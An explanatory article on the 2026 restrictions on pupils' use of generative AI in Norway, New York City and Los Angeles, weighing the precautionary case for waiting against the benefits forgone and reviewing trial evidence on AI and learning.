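# Banning AI tools in schools: precaution, reversibility and the record of past school reforms

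## What school AI bans restrict and how they came about

A school AI ban is a rule that stops pupils from using artificial intelligence, or some forms of it, in their schoolwork. American school districts wrote the first such rules within weeks of the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, districts began to retreat from the best known of these bans. A second, broader wave came in 2026. Norway's government announced in June that primary pupils should have almost no access to AI at school. On 2 September New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the United States, each suspended most pupil use of AI for the 2026–27 school year. Together, the two cities' rules cover close to a million children.

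Officials give slightly different reasons for these policies. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, promised to spend the year of the ban studying what the technology does, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the firmer claim that research shows uncritical use of generative AI makes pupils more likely to skip important steps in learning, as reported in Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* ("Clear message from the government"). How well either reason supports a ban depends partly on what the ban restricts, and the 2026 policies restrict considerably less than the word "ban" suggests.

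### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the official statement of the city's current rules, distinguishes it from AI in general, which also includes software that finds patterns and makes predictions. The city restricts only generative AI. Under its definition, the ban does not cover a maths program that predicts which exercise a child should try next, unless the program also generates content for the child.

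Student-facing AI is AI that pupils use themselves. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a lesson plan is not using student-facing AI, even if the class works from that plan.

The products also differ. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is open to any user and any task, and will write an essay as readily as comment on one. A purpose-built tool is designed for teaching and limits what it will answer or do. For example, Edia, which New York is trying in some high-school maths classes, coaches pupils one step at a time and prompts them to explain their reasoning. An embedded AI feature is part of software that a school already uses, such as a search engine or a word processor. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or confidant, have little to do with lessons, but New York's rules mention them by name.

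A moratorium is a ban with a stated end or review date. Journalists and campaigners tend to use "ban", "pause" and "moratorium" interchangeably, though a rule that lapses after a year commits a school system to much less than a ban with no end date.

Many pupils were using AI before any of the 2026 policies existed. In a Norwegian survey of school leaders in autumn 2025, 65% of those in primary schools and 89% of those in lower secondary schools said their pupils used it, according to Digi.no. These are shares of school leaders, not of pupils, and a head who knows of a few pupils using a chatbot counts as much as one whose whole school uses it every day. Even so, the figures suggest that the Norwegian policy applies to a technology that pupils at most primary schools were already using.

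### The ChatGPT bans of 2022–23

When ChatGPT appeared, it could complete many class and homework assignments from a simple prompt, and pupils adopted it faster than teachers did. Los Angeles banned it in December 2022. New York blocked it on district-run devices and networks in January 2023, and other districts, including Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland, soon did the same, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

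The bans targeted a single product, ChatGPT, and the districts did not keep to them for long. By May 2023, David Banks, then chancellor of New York's school system, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, four months after his district had blocked it. In August, the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was looking into a more permissive policy.

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched its own AI platform, Ed, which later failed, as Blume notes in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026). Until this September, the district let pupils use approved generative tools if they were at least 13, had completed lessons in "digital citizenship" and had reviewed its responsible-use policy, a spokesperson told Merod in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026).

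The 2026 policies could also be rolled back, but the politics have changed. Parents and teachers in both cities have formed groups to press for restrictions, and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any rollback.

### Norway

The Norwegian policy arose partly from concern about cheating. Three members of the Storting, Norway's parliament, proposed a motion to prevent pupils from cheating with AI. The education committee's report on the motion, *Innst. 268 S (2025–2026)*, lists their demands, including a secure browser for written assessments, changes to examinations, and clear, age-appropriate guidelines on AI. The Storting unanimously adopted the demand for guidelines in May 2026.

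The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, wrote in a letter published by Stortinget that she had always favoured precaution with digital tools in school. She wrote that AI among the youngest children worried her most, since they are still learning to read, write and calculate. Her Norwegian term, *føre-var*, is also used for the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to leave a possible serious harm unchecked.

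Støre announced the policy on 19 June, at his half-yearly press conference. It has three tiers:

- In years 1 to 7, when children are roughly 6 to 12, schools should as a general rule give pupils no access to AI.
- In years 8 to 10 pupils may use it gradually and cautiously, once their teachers have acquired enough competence.
- In upper secondary school pupils should learn to use AI appropriately, as preparation for further study and work.

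Pupils who need AI-based tools for their education can keep using them at every age. Nordtun also acknowledged that good AI, used well, can help in some situations, such as language teaching, and asked the education directorate to look into those. She does not want schools to stop teaching about AI, and she believes children can learn about it for years before they need to use it.

The headline in Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) fairly describes the first tier, but the measure is legally weaker than "ban" may suggest. The government asked the directorate to issue national recommendations, which Støre called "clear recommendations", as Elster and Sørbø report in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* (2026) ("Støre wants AI out of primary school"). At the same press conference, he proposed a law to guarantee primary and lower secondary schools access to printed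 teaching materials. The government was therefore prepared to legislate on teaching materials but chose a weaker instrument for AI.

Norwegian critics objected to the policy for opposite reasons. Ola Svenneby, a Conservative who had sponsored the original motion, found it surprisingly passive, since the Storting had already voted for guidelines. The leader of Utdanningsforbundet, a teachers' union, welcomed clearer national rules but thought that taking access away from every primary pupil looked very intrusive.

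### New York City

New York began 2026 with a much looser plan. In March the district proposed guidelines with a traffic-light scheme for judging risk. Almost all pupil use fell under the yellow light, which left the decision to the teacher. Noel Hidalgo of BetaNYC, a civic-technology group, says that these guidelines restricted nothing (Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*), which is nearly true for pupils. Even Thomas Sheppard, a parent representative who welcomed the guidance, said in the official release from New York City Public Schools (2026) that the community did not fully understand how AI works or how companies use and protect the data it collects.

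Parents organised against the draft. Fordham (2026) reported that 29 members of the City Council, a majority, signed a letter in June calling for an immediate pause. They complained that the draft contained no measures on the risks to learning and mental health. The district put the guidelines on hold, and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that they had "missed the mark". Over the summer, the district also paused its software purchases.

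On 2 September, Mamdani and Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, from 2-K, a preschool programme for two-year-olds, to 8th grade, whose pupils are mostly 13 or 14. The rule applies to any software with a generative function for pupils, including chatbots, purpose-built tools and embedded features. According to Hidalgo, the district has dropped more than 38 classroom programs or switched off their AI features. Amira, a reading tutor, is one of the programs affected. Campaigners told K-12 Dive that the district was also disabling Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

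High-school pupils, in grades 9 to 12, are outside the moratorium but still face tight restrictions. The district blocks ChatGPT, Claude, similar services and companion chatbots in every grade. All high-school pupils must take two 45-minute modules on how AI works, its biases and its appropriate uses. Those on career courses may use the AI tools that the courses require, under a teacher's supervision. The city also allows five pilot programmes with purpose-built tools, for at most 50,000 pupils and in no more than five classes per school. Pupils using Quill, a reading and writing tool, get 15 minutes a week.

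If 600,000 children are two-thirds of enrolment, the city has some 300,000 high-school pupils, and the pilots can reach only about one in six of them. For a teenager outside the pilots and the career courses, AI at school consists of an hour and a half of lessons about it. Younger children may not get any AI lessons, as Hidalgo points out that the announcement describes none below 9th grade.

The rules are considerably looser for adults. Teachers may use AI tools that have passed the district's checks to plan lessons and do administrative work. They may not use AI to grade, monitor behaviour or make decisions such as those about promotion and graduation. Only qualified staff may provide counselling.

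The moratorium also exempts assistive technology in a pupil's disability plan, which federal law requires the district to provide. Pupils with disabilities and pupils learning English keep other tools they need. The same announcement limited individual screen time. It allowed none through 2nd grade and recommended a daily maximum of half an hour from 3rd to 5th grade, rising to 45 minutes from 6th to 8th. These limits apply to all screens, with or without AI, though press coverage often treats the two policies as one.

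Mamdani's office also promised a review of every technology tool in the schools and a ban on any that is not "mission-critical to learning". The district is not yet equipped for such a review. Its current approval process checks data privacy and security, and the district says it has yet to build the capacity to judge bias or instructional effectiveness.

A new body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, will assess the moratorium and the pilots and is due to report in April 2027. Its members come from both sides of the argument. Robert Carroll, a state assemblyman who has introduced similar legislation, and Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, both say they will serve on the city's advisory panel.

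The AI Moratorium Coalition, the alliance of parents, pupils and teachers that had led the campaign, had wanted a two-year moratorium covering all ages. It called the result a step in the right direction and asked the city to extend it.

### Los Angeles

Hours after New York's announcement, Los Angeles produced a policy that was simpler on paper but came about in a stranger way. In June, the elected school board had voted for strict limits on screen time but set none on AI. Instead, it created a committee to recommend an AI policy by the following year. At the committee's first meeting, on 2 September, district staff told it that software was already blocking generative AI on pupils' laptops and tablets. Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, describes surprise among the board members and parents there. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches at the podium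 to say thank you.

The restriction covers an estimated 378,000 pupils in all grades, so it goes further than New York's for teenagers, who lose the access that the old rule gave them from the age of 13. The district told Merod that it was restricting all student access to generative AI platforms while staff review classroom use and safeguards, but it can enforce only part of this. On district Chromebooks, a web filter called Lightspeed blocks any website or app that it classes as an AI tool, and tablets have a comparable program. The block applies to a personal device only if the pupil signs in there with a district profile. Otherwise, Dale reports, the district has no mechanism or policy to stop pupils from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices.

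Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, was surprised by the decision but largely agreed with it, and said she did not expect the pause to last for ever. Her committee has meetings scheduled until April 2027, when New York's coalition is due to report. In November the district announced a survey of parents, pupils and staff to help it decide how schools should use AI (Yu (2026), in *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*). The district is therefore consulting people after imposing its ban, whereas New York gathered public comment in the spring, before it settled its policy.

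### The policies compared

| | Norway | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ages covered** | Years 1–7: almost no access. Years 8–10: cautious use. Upper secondary: pupils learn appropriate use | Age 2 to 8th grade: no student-facing generative AI. Grades 9–12: limited use | All grades |
| **Tools covered** | "Artificial intelligence", with no narrower definition in the government's terms | All software with student-facing generative AI; in high school, everything except approved tools | Websites and apps that the filter classes as AI tools |
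| **Devices covered** | No distinction by device | No distinction by device; the rule attaches to software, and binds outside organisations that teach in school hours | District laptops and tablets; personal devices only under a district login |
| **Teacher use** | Outside the limits; teachers of years 8–10 must gain competence before pupils get access | Planning and administration allowed; grading and decisions about pupils forbidden | Outside the limits, which apply to students |
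| **Exemptions** | Pupils who need AI-based tools | Assistive technology; necessary tools for pupils with disabilities and English learners; career courses | District describes the restriction as covering all students |
| **Duration** | No end date; the directorate reviews the recommendations continuously | 2026–27 school year; report due April 2027 | 2026–27 school year; committee meets until April 2027 |
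| **Who decided** | National government, after a vote in parliament | Mayor and chancellor | District staff, ahead of the board's committee |
| **Main accounts** | Digi.no; Elster and Sørbø | New York City Public Schools; NYC Mayor's Office | Dale; Merod |

All three policies are partial, in different ways. New York's rules are the most detailed, but they leave a third of its pupils outside the moratorium proper. Los Angeles exempts no age group, but its block covers only the district's own devices and accounts. Norway's policy applies nationwide and has no end date, but it is advisory, and even its strictest tier applies only "as a general rule". By the definition given earlier, only the two American policies are moratoriums. None of the three stops teachers from preparing lessons with AI, so pupils covered by a ban may still be given worksheets written by a chatbot.

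The row on tools does not show a practical dispute over whether districts can ban AI features embedded in other software. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education-technology organisation Digital Promise, told K-12 Dive that he did not see how a district could do this, and compared it to taking the added sugar out of food. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, told Education Week (2026) that districts can "turn off" the most problematic generative parts of their software, although she would rather see schools or communities decide than a whole city at once. The roughly 38 programs that New York has dropped or altered support Jones's view, at least for software whose AI features the district can turn off.

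In November, Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). Districts must then either accept some AI or give up the search engine, which is a harder decision than whether to block a chatbot's website.

### State and federal positions

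American states have so far paid more attention to screens than to AI specifically. In April, Education Week (2026) counted at least 17 states that had passed or were considering bills to limit digital technology during school hours. California, by contrast, convened a group under a 2024 law to write a model AI policy for schools. The state's education department published the policy in July and sent it to superintendents across the state (California Department of Education's *Release of Model Policy* (2026)). Two months later, Los Angeles blocked its pupils' access to AI tools.

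The federal government, by contrast, has promoted AI in schools. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to expand AI training grants and classroom resources for schools, citing economic competitiveness (Fortune, 2026). In summer 2026 the US Department of Education issued a letter defending classroom technology as distinct from children's recreational screen use. Brizard thinks New York's policy does not follow that letter, but the department acknowledged in it that such decisions belong to states and local authorities. The next large decision could come from Chicago, where school board candidates have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

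## The argument for waiting until effects are known

Mamdani promised to study AI while New York's ban is in force, whereas Støre said that research already shows harm from uncritical use. These positions need different defences. An official who knows that a tool harms pupils can ban it on that ground, but one who does not know needs a reason to act before the evidence arrives. Supporters of bans often cite the precautionary principle as that reason. Emily Cherkin, a screen-time consultant who helped write a call for a five-year pause, said that the principle "must be employed" (Gioino, 2026, *Doctors and education experts who studied AI's impact on the young*).

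### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of environmental policy and has many versions, some of them incompatible. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes versions ranging from those no reasonable person could reject to those that would require a fundamental rethinking of regulation.

The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations text, contains a well-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This does not otherwise change the burden of proof. Someone who wants a school ban on these terms must still give grounds for thinking that the harm could be serious or irreversible and that the ban would be cost-effective.

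The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further in two ways. It covers all threats of harm to health or the environment, including those that are neither serious nor irreversible. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. In a school, that would be the company selling an AI tutor or the district that wants to use it. Sunstein points out that how heavy this burden is depends on what the proponent has to show. A company could test within a year whether its tutor raises maths scores. Showing that the tutor does no harm of any kind to a child's development would take far longer, and might be impossible.

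Fairplay, a child-advocacy group that leads a coalition of more than 250 organisations and experts, sets a burden of proof that is almost impossible to meet. One of its conditions for allowing a product in schools is that it "demonstrate absolute safety". No textbook or climbing frame could pass that test. Cherkin defends the coalition's approach by comparing AI with medicine, saying that parents would be horrified if a children's hospital offered an untested drug because of its potential. The comparison is a good argument for testing, but drug regulators do not demand absolute safety. They approve medicines with known side effects when the benefits are larger, and they rely on trials in which patients take the medicine. By contrast, Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), a sample policy for districts, would have them end all classroom pilots of generative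 AI within three months, so districts that adopted it would have to rely on evidence from pupils elsewhere.

### The argument in steps

The case for a ban can do without absolute safety. It runs as follows:

1. Generative AI may seriously harm pupils' learning or wellbeing.
2. Nobody yet knows how large the harm is, or whether the benefits outweigh it.
3. Keeping AI out of schools for a limited time costs pupils little.
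4. If the harm occurs, schools will find it hard to repair for the cohort that suffered it, meaning the children who pass through a given school year together.
5. When a possible harm is serious, uncertain and hard to repair, and waiting is cheap, schools ought to wait.

Therefore, schools should keep pupils from using generative AI until more is known.

This form of the argument needs only the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle. A harm that is serious and hard to repair fits the declaration's phrase "serious or irreversible damage", and a ban counts as one of its "cost-effective measures" if little is lost by waiting.

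The premises about the state of knowledge and the difficulty of repairing harm are factual. The premises that the harm is serious and that pupils lose little by waiting mix fact with judgement. Researchers can measure whether pupils who rely on chatbots write worse essays unaided, but not whether that is a serious loss when software can write essays. They can also measure what pupils miss during a ban, but people will still disagree about whether it is "little". The fifth premise, about how much risk adults should accept on behalf of children, is entirely a value judgement.

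The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a ban would prevent the harm. Testimony to the US Senate's education committee (HELP) describes AI as an "arrival technology", which pupils and teachers brought into schools through their own habits before schools could assess it. A school rule cannot postpone that arrival. Fairplay's model policy explicitly does not cover pupils' unsanctioned use, so it postpones only the use that schools approve.

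### How well the premises hold up

The harm that supporters describe most often is cognitive offloading, which means having a tool do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. Adults who offload a task usually have the skill already, but Cherkin worries that children will never build it, and so will "have none to offload". Andy Smarick, a former president of Maryland's state board of education, makes the same point about arithmetic in the Defense of Freedom Institute's *Is AI yet another seductive and "innovative" edu-fad that will harm students?* Children do hundreds and then thousands of sums so that they notice patterns, which they later need for algebra. A chatbot that supplies the answers removes this practice.

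This mechanism is plausible, and it applies most clearly to pupils who let a chatbot do the whole task. Some direct observation also supports it. *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It's Time to Ban Generative AI* (Friedler and Turner Lee, 2025) describes what computer science teachers call the "junior-year wall", in which some university students who had relied on AI in introductory programming courses could not even begin their third-year assignments. Friedler saw this in her own course, but this is a teacher's impression without a comparison group, and some of those students might have struggled anyway.

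Friedler and Turner Lee acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether all generative AI use hurts learning or whether some of it helps. Fairplay's coalition is less consistent. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) asserts that generative AI "undermines and erodes cognitive development", but Fairplay told the press that the long-run effects are unclear. These statements could both be true if the short-term harm is established and the long-term effects are not. But if the coalition is confident about the harm, it has less need for a precautionary argument and more difficulty explaining why the ban should expire after five years.

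Smarick uses history to support the claim that pupils lose little by waiting. He says that people in the West have 2,500 years of written records on how to teach, and that pupils will be fine without AI "for another couple of years". That may well be true of most pupils. However, he also says that the fashion for "whole language" reading lessons damaged the reading of millions of children, especially poorer ones. By his own account, then, ordinary teaching can also harm children, and a child it is failing loses more by waiting than one who is doing well.

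The claim about repair rests mostly on analogies with phones and social media. Leonie Haimson, who co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, told Gioino that it took more than ten years to ban phones from schools. Smarick thinks a two-year moratorium a decade ago could have spared a generation much anxiety and bullying. These examples suggest that schools are slow to withdraw a technology once pupils have it, but they don't show whether later teaching can make up for a year or two of poor learning.

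### Who wants to wait, and for what

Supporters of waiting come from across American politics, and they disagree about what should end the wait. In *It's Time for a Moratorium on AI in Schools*, Smarick, now at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think-tank, proposes that states suspend the use of AI in schools and universities for two years while school boards and university governors deliberate and write policies. He cites Ohio, which has a statewide policy, as a model. His pause could therefore end on time even if researchers had learned nothing new.

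Friedler and Turner Lee want schools to bar pupils from using generative AI for essays, homework, study help and coding until its effects on learning are known and there are enough safeguards. They set no date and do not specify how much evidence would be enough, so the ban could last indefinitely. They would exempt only classes in which pupils build AI systems or study how AI works and affects society.

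Fairplay would use the five years to set up independent audits, a process for vetting new products, a public register of the AI tools in schools, and new regulations. The coalition would permanently exclude any product that fails. In 2024, Ben Williamson, Alex Molnar and Faith Boninger had similarly called for schools to stop adopting AI until there was effective public oversight, in the National Education Policy Center's *Time for a Pause*. This was partly because they saw unregulated AI as a danger to democracy and individual freedom, a concern that good test scores would not address.

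In New York, the moratorium coalition asked for a two-year pause. *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (Touré, 2026) reports that the coalition delivered a petition with nearly 2,000 signatures in April. Brad Lander, the former city comptroller, told its rally that letting AI do schoolwork was like "sending a robot to the gym to exercise for you". In Chicago, the pledge for school board candidates is for a three-year pause.

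Rebecca Winthrop, who studies innovation in education, makes the most moderate version of this argument. In Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026), she borrows the phrase "slow down to go fast" from a district leader who audited screen time and teaching methods before introducing new tools. Like the others, she cites risks to learning, but she also argues from trust. Utah audited its schools' software and found that half of the tools did not comply with their privacy agreements. New York's draft guidelines drew about 6,500 public comments. Winthrop concludes that schools should win families' support before they expand pupils' use of AI. Favourable trial results would not remove this reason for waiting, because parents can distrust the company that sells a tool even if the tool works.

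| Proposal | Length | Who would wait | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarick | Two years | School pupils and university students | Ordinary search engines |
| Friedler and Turner Lee | Until effects are known and safeguards are sufficient | Pupils using AI for schoolwork | Classes about AI |
| Fairplay | Five years | Pre-kindergarten to 12th grade | Legally required accommodations, medical need, and uses "strictly necessary" to a curriculum objective |
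| Winthrop | No fixed period | Pupils, mainly as users of general-purpose chatbots | Assistive and translation tools, computing and career courses |

Of the proposals with a fixed term, Fairplay's is the longest, but its exceptions are broader than its rhetoric suggests. If a course's stated objective is that pupils learn to use a chatbot critically, they need a chatbot to meet it, so an administrator could approve much the same classes that Friedler and Turner Lee would allow.

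### The benefits that pupils forgo

Sunstein objects that strong precaution rules out every option. Read literally, it forbids any step that might do harm until someone has shown that the step is safe. But a ban may do harm too, because some pupils may lose help that would have worked, so a city that applied the principle strictly could neither allow AI nor ban it. Sunstein had arsenic, nuclear power and genetically modified food in mind, but the same reasoning applies to schools.

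He thinks people overlook this because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and assume that the natural state of things is safe. Parents, for example, may notice a child who cannot write a paragraph without a chatbot, but they are unlikely to notice one who would have learned to read a year earlier with a good reading tutor.

Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, gives an example of a benefit that schools might lose by being cautious. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, he defends New Mexico's use of software from Amira to screen young children for reading difficulties. The software listens to them read aloud and marks where they stumble. It flagged 16.7% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, close to national estimates, whereas the state's previous screener had flagged as many as 45%. Casap argues that fewer false alarms leave more help for the children who need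 it.

The figures come from the state department that chose the software, and a lower rate alone does not show that the software identifies the right children. Casap's comparison with vaccine refusal also goes too far, because the research he calls settled is about teaching phonics, not Amira's product. He adds that Amira's screener is not the kind of generative tool that New York and Los Angeles set out to restrict. But his fear that bans will spread to other products has some basis, because Amira's reading tutor is among the programs affected in New York.

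Supporters of a ban have three replies, one of which is that a ban can include exceptions. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English. New York's moratorium exempts tools that both groups need, and Winthrop cites such exemptions as evidence that schools can slow down without losing the clearest benefits. Exemptions protect pupils whose needs officials already recognise, but they do nothing for an ordinary struggling reader without a disability plan.

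In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs (2011) argues that putting the burden of proof on firms gives them a clear incentive to research the risks of their products. A company that can sell to schools without evidence has little commercial reason to pay for a trial, even though it is usually better placed than a parent to run one. However, Fairplay's plan weakens this incentive by giving a failed product no second chance. Software companies revise their products constantly, and a company that expects one failure to shut it out permanently may not submit its product at all.

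The third reply is to fall back on the weak version of the principle, which Sunstein himself accepts. He suggests matching the response to the evidence: weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence controls. On this scale, a ban based only on a plausible worry looks premature unless little would be lost by it. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the demand for absolute safety, but not the five-step argument, which already counts what is lost by waiting. Supporters must still show that this loss is small. They also cannot treat only AI's harms as hard to repair, since a six-year-old who misses a year of effective reading help does not get that year back either.

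### Preparation for work

New York's education department answered the campaigners in April that many pupils already use AI and that schools must prepare them for "the workplace of the future". The Learning Counsel, a trade publication, published the sharper objection that moratoriums risk leaving pupils less ready for higher education, work and civic life.

Smarick is unconvinced because, he says, technology enthusiasts promised five or ten years ago that the jobs of the future would be in coding, and now AI can write the code. The example shows how poorly people predict the job market. But it also counts against any confident prediction that pupils can safely ignore AI, so it does not prove him right.

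A better reply distinguishes learning about AI from using it to learn other subjects. Littlejohn, in *Call the Midwife*, says it is critical that American pupils learn to use AI but "quite another matter" to have them use AI to learn. Smarick adds that adults who use AI well at work have already done the reading and writing that let them judge its output. Michael Bloomberg, whose company has invested in AI for more than 15 years, likewise writes in a column carried by ArcaMax that serving customers and serving children are "two very different challenges".

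The distinction helps only if schools teach pupils about AI while banning them from using it. Marcinek (2026), in *We Can Limit AI Without Leaving Kids Unprepared*, supports much of New York's decision but argues that "a moratorium is not a plan". He worries that schools will leave this teaching to families, some of whom are much better able to do it than others. His worry is reasonable, because New York requires lessons about AI in high school but has announced none for younger pupils. But any harm from a one-year ban to a young child's career must be very small, because the tools will have changed many times before the child applies for a job.

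### Why demand proof now?

Schools have rarely asked for proof of a product's effects before adopting it. Rick Hess, an education commentator, complained in Education Week that nobody thought to demand evidence of efficacy until schools had spent billions on devices and applications. Weber (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, traces this habit back to film and radio in the 1920s and 1930s. If schools accepted those products on trust, and still buy textbooks and software the same way, singling out AI looks arbitrary.

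Supporters of waiting can answer that past laxity does not justify more of it. Hess is criticising that laxity, not defending AI, and Smarick cites education's long list of failed fashions in support of a pause. Supporters can also argue that AI differs from older classroom technologies. Jennifer Weber argues in the Manhattan Institute's *Setting Classroom Expectations in the Age of AI* (2026) that television and computers changed how pupils received information but left the fundamental process alone. Unlike a film about the French Revolution, AI can write the essay that pupils are set afterwards.

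These are good answers, but they leave an inconsistency. During a ban, pupils often use another program or worksheet that nobody has tested either, and it seems safer only because it is familiar. New York's promised review of every technology tool in its schools would deal with this, if the city carries it out.

### Six-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds

More than 30 American states have issued guidance on AI in schools, according to the Manhattan Institute, but none of it addresses the age at which children should use the technology. The argument for waiting changes considerably with a child's age.

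Much of the supporters' evidence concerns older students. Friedler's programmers were university students, and Smarick's examples include students who have AI summarise *Pride and Prejudice* or *Crime and Punishment*. Yet Norway and New York restrict the youngest pupils most. The American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, likewise wants to ban student-facing AI, including digital tutors, only in elementary school, according to Education Week. The case for protecting six-year-olds therefore rests largely on the inference that they have more to lose if a tool does the practice for them, because they are still learning to read, write and count. That inference is sensible, and waiting would barely affect their preparation for work. Mamdani made much the same point when he rejected what he described to reporters as the industry's view that AI in early education is inevitable and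 necessary, Fortune reported.

The balance is less clear for seventeen-year-olds. Most can already read and write, though they may still lose practice in constructing an argument. They will soon be at work or university, where nobody will enforce the school's rule, so a year's ban could remove their last chance to use AI with guidance at school. In *What Playgrounds Can Teach Us About AI in Schools*, Nathan Kraai, a school director of innovation, recalls the hazardous playgrounds of his childhood and argues that schools must balance safety against children's need to learn to manage risk. That need is more pressing for students about to leave school than for those just starting.

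How hard the harm is to repair depends less clearly on age. A six-year-old has more than a decade of schooling left to catch up, but weak reading will hamper every subject in the meantime. A seventeen-year-old has fewer skills at stake but hardly any school time left. On balance, precaution supports a ban in the early years more strongly than it supports one covering all grades, like the one in Los Angeles.

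### Chatbots and purpose-built tools

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think-tank, warns policymakers against treating AI as "a single, uniform technology", since products differ in function and risk. Winthrop similarly finds significant risks in "wide" use of general-purpose chatbots and meaningful benefits in "narrow" tools, which use vetted content as part of good teaching. If she is right, the possible harm from AI and the benefits lost by waiting both depend on the product. A chatbot that will write a whole essay threatens students' practice more than a tutor that prompts them for the next step, and banning the tutor gives up more of AI's potential benefits.

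Designing an AI tool for schools does not remove the uncertainty about its effects, however. Winthrop's own example is Estonia, which gave pupils in grades 11 and 12 a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had developed with Estonian education experts to support reasoning. After a year, teachers reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administrative work, but 73.4% of them agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Many students said they turned to AI before a teacher. These are survey answers, and Winthrop does not compare these schools with similar ones that lacked the tool. Students may also have used other chatbots to produce the work they could not explain. The survey is a reason to test purpose-built tools separately, but it cannot show that they are as harmful as general ones.

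Fairplay's coalition wants the same ban to cover ChatGPT and products made for schools, such as Khanmigo and MagicSchool. It says that pupils who study with AI tutors do worse on tests even when the tutors are programmed to withhold answers. This claim is the coalition's most direct reason for including the school products, so it matters a great deal whether the trials support it.

Kelly, a campaigner for the New York moratorium, gives a more practical reason. She writes in the newsletter of the group PACES that "there's time for sorting later" and that for now the campaign has a moratorium to win. Sorting good products from bad takes expertise, and New York's school system admits that it has not yet built the capacity to judge whether a tool teaches effectively. A district in that position can reasonably block everything for a while, but it will need that capacity before it can decide which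 products to let back in.

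## What trials of AI in learning have found so far

One premise of the argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how large AI's harms to pupils are, or whether the benefits outweigh them. That was nearly true in late 2025. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed 818 papers and found only 14 studies of students' own use of AI that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None took place in an American school. By November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues, from the same Stanford University group, could list 42. Researchers now know a fair amount about how AI affects teenagers' test scores over a few weeks or months, but very little about its effects on children under 10, who face the strictest rules in both Norway and New York.

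Most of these studies are randomised trials, in which researchers assign pupils, classes or schools by lot to use a tool or not. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the tool. They usually report that difference as an effect size, measured in standard deviations (SD) of pupils' scores. An effect of 0.25 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. For comparison, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring at roughly 0.3 SD, and that of maths practice software without a chatbot at 0.05 to 0.20 SD.

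A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group did instead and whether pupils could use the AI during the final test. A better essay written with ChatGPT open is weak evidence of what the pupil has learned.

### The Turkish high-school trial

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a large high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) tested two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised without AI, some used a plain chat window much like ChatGPT, and some used a tutoring version that drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints without revealing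 the answer.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, while the tutoring group scored about the same.

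Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had tried to use the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their own learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work. Judging either product by pupils' classwork would have badly misled a teacher.

The trial covered only four sessions at one school, used a model from 2023, and did not show how long the loss lasted. But other research has also found a gap between students' work with AI and their work without it. In a semester-long trial with 155 American university students, included in Walker and colleagues' review, AI feedback on mathematical proofs improved homework but not exam scores. According to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD, an intergovernmental research body, also found that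 gains often disappear and sometimes reverse once students lose the AI.

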